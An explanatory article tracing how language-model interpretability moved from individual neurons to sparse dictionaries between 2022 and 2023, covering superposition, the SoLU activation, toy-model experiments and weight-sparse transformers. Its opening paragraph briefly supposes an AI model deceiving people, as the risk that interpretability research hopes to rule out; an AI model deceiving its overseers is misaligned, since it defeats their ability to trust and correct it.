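# The 2022–2023 pivot of language-model interpretability from neurons to sparse dictionaries

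## Neurons, features and the obstacle researchers faced in early 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from a trained neural network's internal numbers, what computation the network carries out. Many researchers in the field hope this work will make AI systems safer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the most ambitious version of this hope, "enumerative safety", in which people could use a complete list of everything a model represents to guarantee that it will not, for example, deceive them.

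Between June 2022 and October 2023, interpretability researchers changed the unit they used to study language models. They had started with the individual neuron, but by the end of this period several groups were breaking a network's activity into a larger set of learned directions, called a sparse dictionary. One persistent problem with neurons led to the change, and understanding it requires a rough idea of what a language model consists of.

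### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. Most modern language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token's vector separately.

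For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a matrix of weights and adds its result back. The stream itself does no processing, so at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a shared channel through which the layers communicate.

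Leaving out some minor terms, an MLP layer computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{out}\,h$$

where $x$ is the residual stream vector, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are matrices of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate in turn. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The coordinates of $h$ are the layer's neurons, and the value of a coordinate on a given token is that neuron's activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

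Although a network's weights specify it completely, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers also need to interpret its activations. The paper compared the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's variables. A line of code that multiplies two variables is hard to understand until the reader knows that one holds a price and the other a tax rate. Similarly, a weight that links two neurons makes sense only to someone who knows what the neurons stand for.

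Each unit also has to make sense on its own. Even if each neuron in a layer of 512 could only be on or off, the layer would have about $10^{154}$ possible patterns, too many to study one by one. If the layer's activity splits into parts that people can understand independently, they need only one description per part.

Researchers call these parts features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conceded in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the word is hard to define. They considered "any function of the input", which is too loose, and "any property humans understand", which would exclude properties that a network has discovered but people have not. They tentatively settled on a third definition, which they noted is slightly circular, that a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They also assumed that each feature corresponds to a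 direction in activation space. Under this assumption, when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

### Why neurons came first

The simplest possibility is that each neuron is a feature, and work on image models gave researchers good reason to think so. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and described what they found in *Zoom In* (2020). Their strongest evidence was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that fire on curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. When they optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, curves appeared. When they rotated a photograph that excited it, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the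 neuron for the next orientation started firing. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their account of how the detector works, and the replacement behaved much like the original.

The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* tested whether these neurons also had an unrelated function, and concluded that any such function would have to be rare. Other neurons in the same model detected dog heads or cars. Not everyone thought such cases were typical. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts.

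The architecture also gives researchers a reason to look at neurons, because the nonlinearity treats their coordinates specially. If two neurons have inputs (3, −1), ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the inputs by a quarter turn first gives (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). Because rotating the coordinates of an MLP layer changes what the layer computes, interpretability researchers say that it has a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, because only matrix multiplication and addition touch it. One could rotate it by any amount, undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, and have a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. There is some reason to expect a neuron to, although a privileged basis only makes features more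 likely to line up with neurons and doesn't guarantee that they will.

### The obstacle

In language models, individual neurons mostly don't correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It comes from a very small model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, while neurons that respond to one thing are called monosemantic. We learn little about the text from knowing that this neuron has fired, and switching it off would disturb the model's handling of at least four kinds of text at once.

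Image models have polysemantic neurons too. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no blend of them, so they thought it wasn't detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. They also explained why even a few such neurons make a network much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually. The problem looked worse in language models. Geva and colleagues, whose 2020 work the Alignment Forum post also cites, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

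By the end of 2021, researchers had begun to understand the attention layers of transformers but not the MLP layers. That year, Elhage and colleagues reverse engineered one- and two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the rest of such a model is matrix multiplication, so they could expand the whole model into a sum of separate paths from input token to output score without interpreting the activations in between. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. The heads did this even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the ordinary statistics of English could not explain the behavior.

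That trick doesn't work on MLP layers because they are nonlinear. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads also interact with them, so researchers could hope to understand less than one third of a model without understanding its MLP layers. The obvious way forward was to find neurons that people could interpret individually, but the same authors reported "limited success" in finding them.

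### The superposition hypothesis

Training might produce polysemantic neurons by chance. Neurons that seem polysemantic might also be detecting genuine categories that humans fail to recognise, a possibility that Elhage and colleagues said in "Softmax Linear Units" (SoLU) they could not entirely rule out. They favoured the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving features directions that overlap slightly. The features then cannot each have their own neuron, so some polysemantic neurons are inevitable.

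The idea rests partly on geometry. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. A layer with a few hundred neurons can therefore hold a great many nearly independent directions.

Superposition also depends on most features being rarely active. Very little text contains Korean or HTTP requests, for example. Overlapping directions cause interference, in which one active feature partly registers as another, but there is little interference if few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and remarked that this makes sense as a way of saving space, since a passage is almost never in two languages at once. Later in 2022, researchers studied mathematically when a network gains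 from superposition and by how much.

Olah and colleagues had already described a suggestive case of superposition in 2020. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that cleanly detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Difficulty in telling cars from dogs is an unlikely explanation, because the network had separated them one layer earlier. Still, this was one circuit in one image model. In June 2022, "Softmax Linear Units" acknowledged that the field treated superposition as the default mostly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, despite "little evidence".

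If the hypothesis is right, no rotation of the coordinates can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than the $n$ available axes. The residual stream should be even more crowded. According to the arithmetic in the 2021 paper, the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers after it.

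The basic picture has largely lasted. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states it as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features. The same paper amends the picture by noting that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

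### Dictionary learning

There was already a family of methods for this kind of problem. Dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, looks for a set of directions such that each data vector is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is an activation vector, the $d_i$ are the directions in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input (zero for most $i$), and $b$ is a constant offset. A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions is overcomplete. The aim is to be able to say things like the example in *Explaining taking features out of superposition*, a LessWrong post, in which a model outputs "prince" because its activations equal 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young.

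In a hypothetical layer with two neurons and three features, suppose academic citations have the direction (1, 0), Korean text (0, 1) and HTTP requests (0.6, 0.8). An HTTP request that activates its feature with strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4), so both neurons fire. Someone who inspects each neuron separately will find that the first responds to citations and HTTP requests, and the second to Korean text and HTTP requests.

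Now suppose we have only the activations and know nothing about the features. The data include (2, 0), (5, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3), (3, 4) and (1.5, 2). These points fall on three lines through the origin. A dictionary with one direction along each line reproduces every point using a single nonzero coefficient. The two neuron axes also reproduce every point, but (3, 4) then requires two coefficients that add up to 7, instead of a single coefficient of 5. A method that penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients will therefore select the three directions and so recover the features.

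The same example shows how the method can fail. A page with a citation at strength 3 and Korean text at strength 4 would also produce (3, 4), and the sparsest reading of it, an HTTP request, would be wrong. Dictionary learning is trustworthy only so far as such coincidences are rare. (Two dimensions make the overlap look much worse than it would be with hundreds.)

None of this was new in 2022. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) set out to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They trained a dictionary of 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes, requiring only that the patterns reproduce the patches accurately with few active at a time. Most of the patterns were small, localised, oriented edges, much like those the cells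 respond to. They also ran the method on artificial images whose ingredients they had chosen, so that they could check its results against a right answer, which is unknown for real data. The method recovered the ingredients even when they overlapped.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied the technique to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with more common senses weighted more heavily. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained the embeddings, and compared the new vectors with the predicted sums. The cosine similarity (1 would mean the same direction) was as high as 0.9 when they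 merged few pairs, and it stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

They then learned roughly 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space, allowing each word at most five. The directions for "tie" included one near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "scoreline" and "goalless", and one near "wires" and "cables". Another, near "operatic" and "soprano", looks like a mistake, and the authors say the last one or two directions for a word are often mistakes.

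The closest forerunner of the later work is *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), by Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen. They learned a single overcomplete dictionary for the outputs of all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer transformer. One direction responded to the word "left". In the model's input vectors it was active for every sense of the word, but by layer 4 its strongest activations were all for the verb, as in "he left the room". Its activation alone separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other directions responded to strings of consecutive adjectives, or to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets.

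Yun and colleagues also reported that the individual coordinates of BERT's layers had no clear meaning. This is only weak evidence against the interpretability of neurons, because the coordinates came from the outputs of whole blocks (the residual stream), where there was little reason to expect them to be meaningful. The results showed that dictionary learning could find interpretable directions in a transformer, but left open whether it would do better than neurons in an MLP layer, where a privileged basis gives neurons an advantage.

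Before turning to dictionary learning, Anthropic's researchers tried to train a model with less superposition, which they reasoned in the SoLU paper would be easier than untangling superposition afterwards. The untangling approach advanced at the end of the year, when the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which used a small neural network to learn the dictionary.

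| Date | Work | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Elhage and colleagues, SoLU paper | Changed the activation function of MLP layers to get more interpretable neurons |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues, toy models paper | Produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data |
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features |
| September 2023 | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | Applied sparse autoencoders to pretrained language models |
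| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Decomposed the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer |

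## Experiments that trained models to have clearer neurons

Interpretability researchers usually study existing networks without changing them. In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried changing the network instead. They pointed out in the SoLU paper that people also choose a network's architecture, and that nobody had designed the transformer's MLP layer to avoid polysemantic neurons, so there might be an easy way to improve it. They settled on a new activation function, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ that an MLP layer applies to its neurons.

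### The softmax linear unit

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so GeLU multiplies each neuron's input by a factor that depends on that input alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

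The multiplication is elementwise. The softmax factors add up to 1 across the layer, so one neuron's factor can increase only if others decrease.

Suppose four neurons have the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). The exponentials are about 54.6 for the large inputs and 2.7 for the small ones, which gives softmax factors of about 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying each input by its factor gives outputs of roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which the paper rounds to (2, 0, 2, 0). The ratio of the large values to the small ones rises from 4 to about 80.

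SoLU also shrinks a feature that spans several neurons much more than one that sits on a single neuron. It turns the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. In a real layer, with thousands of neurons, a feature spread evenly across all of them would shrink far more. A model therefore gets a stronger signal from a feature that has its own neuron, and the researchers hoped this would lead training to push features onto single neurons.

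The first SoLU models seemed much easier to interpret, but they performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop, because if models perform better by representing more features than they have neurons, an activation function that discourages this should make them perform worse.

### How LayerNorm restored the performance

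Elhage and colleagues thought that companies would be unlikely to adopt an architecture with a cost like that, since the largest models already took millions of dollars to train. They found that they could remove the penalty by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and offset, which make no difference here.)

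With the LayerNorm in place, they trained SoLU models and ordinary ones at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model performed about as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. On individual tests, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at the trivia questions in TriviaQA, with no overall trend. The SoLU models trained less than 1% more slowly.

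The researchers had added the LayerNorm because they thought it might fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement had a less welcome cause, which shows up in one line of algebra:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x \cdot e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The sum in the denominator is a single positive number for the whole vector. Dividing every coordinate by it scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, which LayerNorm then cancels. The denominator makes the neurons compete for a fixed total, but it therefore has no effect on what the rest of the model receives. Training with the function $x \cdot e^x$ and no softmax could produce an identical model.

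SoLU shrinks the vector (1, 1, −1, −1), which spans four neurons, to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). LayerNorm then subtracts the mean, 0.19, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.25. This restores the original vector exactly, which removes the penalty on a feature that spans several neurons.

Some of SoLU's effect survives the LayerNorm. The function $x \cdot e^x$ grows much faster than $x$, so when a vector contains both large and small values, the large ones still dominate. But when no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm scales everything up, and later layers can use features that were barely visible before it. This matters for all the results that follow, because the researchers studied the activations before the LayerNorm.

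### The blinded ratings

Elhage and colleagues needed to judge hundreds of neurons to find out whether SoLU had made them easier to interpret. Because carefully studying even a handful of neurons can take months, they only checked whether each one suggested a plausible interpretation at first glance.

Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, they saw typically 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed how strongly it fired on each token. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

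They compared SoLU and ordinary models at five sizes, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The largest had about 50 billion parameters. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models, and another 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not the SoLU, for a total of 660. The raters saw the neurons in random order and didn't know which model each came from.

| Model | Neurons rated interpretable |
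|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| 16 layers, extra LayerNorm only | about halfway between the two |
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 33% |
| SoLU, 64 layers | 42% |

Across the four smaller sizes, the gap of 25 percentage points is based on 240 neurons of each kind and is far too large to be due to chance. But in the largest model, which has 64 layers, the percentages correspond to 20 and 25 neurons out of 60. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the study gives little evidence that SoLU helped in that model. The estimate for LayerNorm alone also comes from just 60 neurons, so "halfway" is only approximate.

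Nobody knows why the benefit faded. The researchers suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would be less likely to recognise in two minutes. They had the impression that the 64-layer model's concepts were more sophisticated. They said that something about depth or optimisation might also weaken SoLU's effect, and concluded that researchers should test interpretability ideas on large models, since what works on small ones may not carry over.

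Two of the three raters found about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the third found about 20% and 60%. After unblinding the data, the team thought the third rater had a higher bar and in particular was less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks weak activations, which would have made them look fainter to the raters, so the third rater's larger gap isn't clear evidence that SoLU's advantage grows under a stricter standard.

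### What the neurons responded to

Elhage and colleagues found the SoLU models much easier to explore. They had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary models despite considerable effort, but they could quickly understand many neurons in the early layers of SoLU models.

The best-supported examples come from the one-layer model, where a neuron only changes the logits of particular next tokens, in proportion to its activation (setting aside a complication from LayerNorm). Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens' logits it raises or lowers, which provides a check that doesn't depend on looking at text. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. Its output weights raised the logits of tokens from random mixed-case strings and lowered those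 of common English words. Other neurons fired on text in capitals, or on a number followed by a comma, as in the middle of "12,000".

In the larger models, neurons at different depths seemed to do different jobs:

- Early neurons often assembled tokens into something more meaningful. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Three others fired on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none of the three fired on the English word.
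- Middle neurons were more abstract. One fired on numbers only when they counted people.
- Late neurons turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helps the model to write "stragglers" in pieces.

They also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text seemed to become separate neurons for particular characters, such as a "3" in hexadecimal. They did not investigate most of these neurons closely, and said they were not very confident in their account of most of them.

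### Features hidden in small activations

The readable neurons might account for only part of what a SoLU layer represents. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the layer has two tiers of features. First-tier features line up with neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Second-tier features span many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active, because LayerNorm then scales up their faint patterns.

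To look for the second tier, the researchers collected text on which a neuron fired at many strengths, not only the text on which it fired most strongly. They did this with the activations before the LayerNorm and again with those after it. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One author sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. Other neurons that had seemed interpretable appeared to follow the same pattern.

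This informal check covered only one neuron, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the person sorting the examples knew which were which. But the result is what one would expect if the model were passing extra features through the layer as small activations. If so, someone who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could think they understood the layer while missing much of what it contained. Elhage and colleagues called SoLU a "double-edged sword" because it makes some features easier to study and probably makes others harder. They still considered it an improvement because they understood more features than before.

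Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features that span many neurons, and recovered when LayerNorm let them through again. "Softmax Linear Units" took this as the first real evidence, though circumstantial, for superposition in language models. But LayerNorm also affects how easily a model trains, which was the original reason for adding it. Some of the recovery may therefore have nothing to do with superposition, and the experiments don't measure how much.

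### Judging a neuron by its strongest examples

Elhage and colleagues lost confidence in the rating study after publication. In a note added to the paper, they wrote that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would indicate whether the neuron is monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when someone is trying to make the strong activations monosemantic.

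SoLU enlarges the gap between strong and weak activations, and the raters look at the strong ones, so it could improve the ratings just by changing which activations they see. Blinding keeps raters from favouring their own model, but it doesn't prevent this. The increase from 35% to 60% therefore shows that SoLU neurons have more coherent strongest activations, but not that more of the neurons are monosemantic. The note says that the measure is probably a poor guide for architectural experiments meant to produce monosemantic neurons. When Anthropic's researchers rated dictionary features in 2023, they sampled from the whole range of activations.

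Researchers already had reason to be wary of interpreting a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described unit 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each collection alone would have supported a different, confident interpretation of the unit.

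To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had chosen each set. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the units. They also found one for 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. Across four collections of text, a unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

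They explain this mostly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences on one theme sit close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a theme, whether or not the direction means anything. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences in another collection will be a different set of neighbours.

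These results do not transfer directly to SoLU. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer gives to a special token at the start of each sentence. These coordinates were not MLP neurons and had no privileged basis, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. The remedy also differs. Testing a neuron on several kinds of text would expose the BERT illusion, but looking only at its strongest activations in each would still miss what it does when it fires weakly. The more general problem in both cases is that a coherent set of top examples is much easier to find than a neuron with a single meaning.

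### Equal-loss solutions in toy models

SoLU only partly worked, but a better design might have succeeded. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* described three strategies for dealing with superposition, one of which was to train models without it. Two months later, a small experiment made that one look promising.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built an artificial task with 512 known features. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover all 512 original values, with squared error as the loss. The researchers then activated one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds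 to only one feature scores 1, and they counted neurons scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the training steps) reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to large numbers of features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, 5 had two, and the other 4 had neurons that fell just short of the threshold for monosemanticity. So at least in this setting, training could produce interpretable neurons without any loss of performance if it was steered to the right solution.

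Jermyn and colleagues found that they could make neurons more monosemantic by adjusting their biases, the constants that a layer adds to its inputs before the ReLU. Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic ones had positive biases. This makes sense because a negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input is fairly large, and small inputs are usually interference from other features. They therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron could fire at that point, so nothing could train until they made the biases decay slowly towards zero and neurons began to activate. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with comparable loss. A more standard method, penalizing the sum of the neurons' activations, did about equally well at its best setting.

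The researchers could also explain most of what these networks did. A feature's neuron did not respond to small inputs, which were probably interference, and gave a slightly conservative estimate of larger ones. Where a feature had two neurons, the second improved the estimate for strong inputs. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of input dimensions, and together they raised every output slightly in proportion to its input. The researchers still did not understand the networks trained without the negative biases at low learning rates, despite having chosen every feature themselves.

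However, the network had twice as many neurons as features. When Jermyn and colleagues reduced the number of neurons to between 256 and 512, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss than the others. Above 512, they had slightly lower loss. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, every language model has too few neurons, and the remedy would be to add a great many more.

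More neurons require more computation. The researchers tried to offset this by removing connections at random, so that each neuron would have fewer weights, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that a smaller, fully connected layer was better for the same computation. They also tried replacing ReLU with SoLU, but the networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without reaching clear results.

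### One-hot activations and the four-feature example

Jermyn and Schiefer later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, which explains why Anthropic gave up this approach. Bricken and colleagues had expected to be able to train a monosemantic language model if they accepted much worse performance. Such a model would have been too weak for practical use but valuable for research. They tried several times to force activations to be sparse during training, going as far as one-hot activations, where only one neuron in the layer is active at a time.

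A one-hot layer cannot contain superposition, because no feature can span several neurons, yet its neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. People often conflate superposition with polysemanticity, but although superposition implies polysemantic neurons, neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues describe these experiments only briefly and base their argument on a small example that shows why this happens.

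Suppose that text contains four features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present at any time, all equally often. Each one determines the next token, which we can call by the same letter. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly when it fires, and otherwise has to spread its prediction evenly over B, C and D:

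$$\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If instead the neuron fires on both A and B, the model is always choosing between two tokens:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition with only one neuron, because a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. A neuron that responds only to A is inactive three quarters of the time, and when it is inactive, three possibilities remain.

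A real language model has far more than four features and one neuron, and more realistic numbers make the effect stronger. With 1,000 equally common features and no neuron, the loss is ln 1000, or 6.91. Adding a neuron that fires on one feature lowers the loss to 6.90, while one that fires on half of them lowers it to 6.21. Most features of text are rare, so a neuron that detects only one of them usually reduces the loss very little.

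Unequal feature frequencies can reverse the result. If A is present half the time and the other three features share the rest equally, a neuron that fires only on A gives a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for one that fires on A and B. This exception is of limited use because it requires a feature that is present about half the time.

The conclusion also doesn't depend much on the assumption that the neuron either fires or doesn't. A neuron with four levels of activation, one for each feature, could in principle give the model enough information to predict the next token exactly. The model's loss could then fall almost to zero, and the neuron would be as polysemantic as possible.

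The example depends much more on the shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the model can give one each to A, B and C and identify D when none fires, so the loss is zero and polysemantic neurons could not improve on it. With two monosemantic neurons, the loss is ½ ln 2, about 0.35, because C and D can't be told apart when neither neuron fires. Two polysemantic neurons can reach zero loss by forming a two-digit code (both fire for A, only the first for B, only the second for C, neither for D). So the incentive for polysemantic neurons comes from having too few neurons for the features, which fits what Jermyn and colleagues saw in their toy networks.

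The choice of loss function also matters. Suppose we score the same predictions by squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the rest). A neuron for A alone gives no error on A and an error of 2/3 on each of the others, averaging 0.5. A neuron for A and B gives an error of 0.5 every time, so the two tie. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can produce ties like this, and can even favour monosemantic neurons when some features are more important than others. The toy networks of 2022 trained on squared error, so their equal-loss solutions were a poor guide to language models in this respect as well.

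Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce a fully monosemantic language model. This seems reasonable for a model with fewer neurons than useful features, but the example doesn't show how polysemantic the neurons have to be, or what would happen if someone found a way to make each neuron take much less compute. A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem because it trains on the squared error between the original activations and their reconstruction, and researchers can make its dictionary as large as their compute allows.

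### Later attempts to train for interpretability

Dictionary learning became the main approach, but some researchers continued to change the models themselves. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that training models with different activation functions raised their automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a neuron's activations from a written explanation. In a larger effort in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with almost all of their weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

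SoLU and the one-hot experiments limited how many neurons could be active at once, while Gao and colleagues mainly limited how many connections each neuron could have. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a full network and tightened the limit as training went on. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also required three quarters of the activations to be zero, a milder restriction.

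They measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, fixing every removed unit at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the Python code used for training.

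The circuit for the quote task has nine connections. A neuron in the first MLP layer fires on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing quote. The circuit can perform the task on its own, and the model does badly at the task when the circuit is removed.

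In a second task, Gao and colleagues found that a model estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over all the tokens so far. This suggested that the model would fail on very long lists, where the average becomes diluted, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too. A successful prediction is better evidence for an interpretation than coherent text snippets are.

These models were trained with cross-entropy loss, so the four-feature argument applies to them, and the results partly match its prediction. Some units in the circuits are monosemantic across all the training text, but others are not. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several units that also have other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition might be useful to any model, or that their models are still too narrow.

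The second possibility relates to the shortage of neurons. When OpenAI researchers made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its performance and its interpretability improved. Jermyn and colleagues had hoped for a similar result when they removed connections from their toy networks. But they chose which connections to remove at random and kept that choice fixed, while the OpenAI models could learn which ones to keep.

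OpenAI's sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because it is hard to skip the zeros efficiently during training. SoLU's original penalty of 30–50% is small by comparison. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledged that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. It proposed either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing models, which would mean returning to untangling networks after training.

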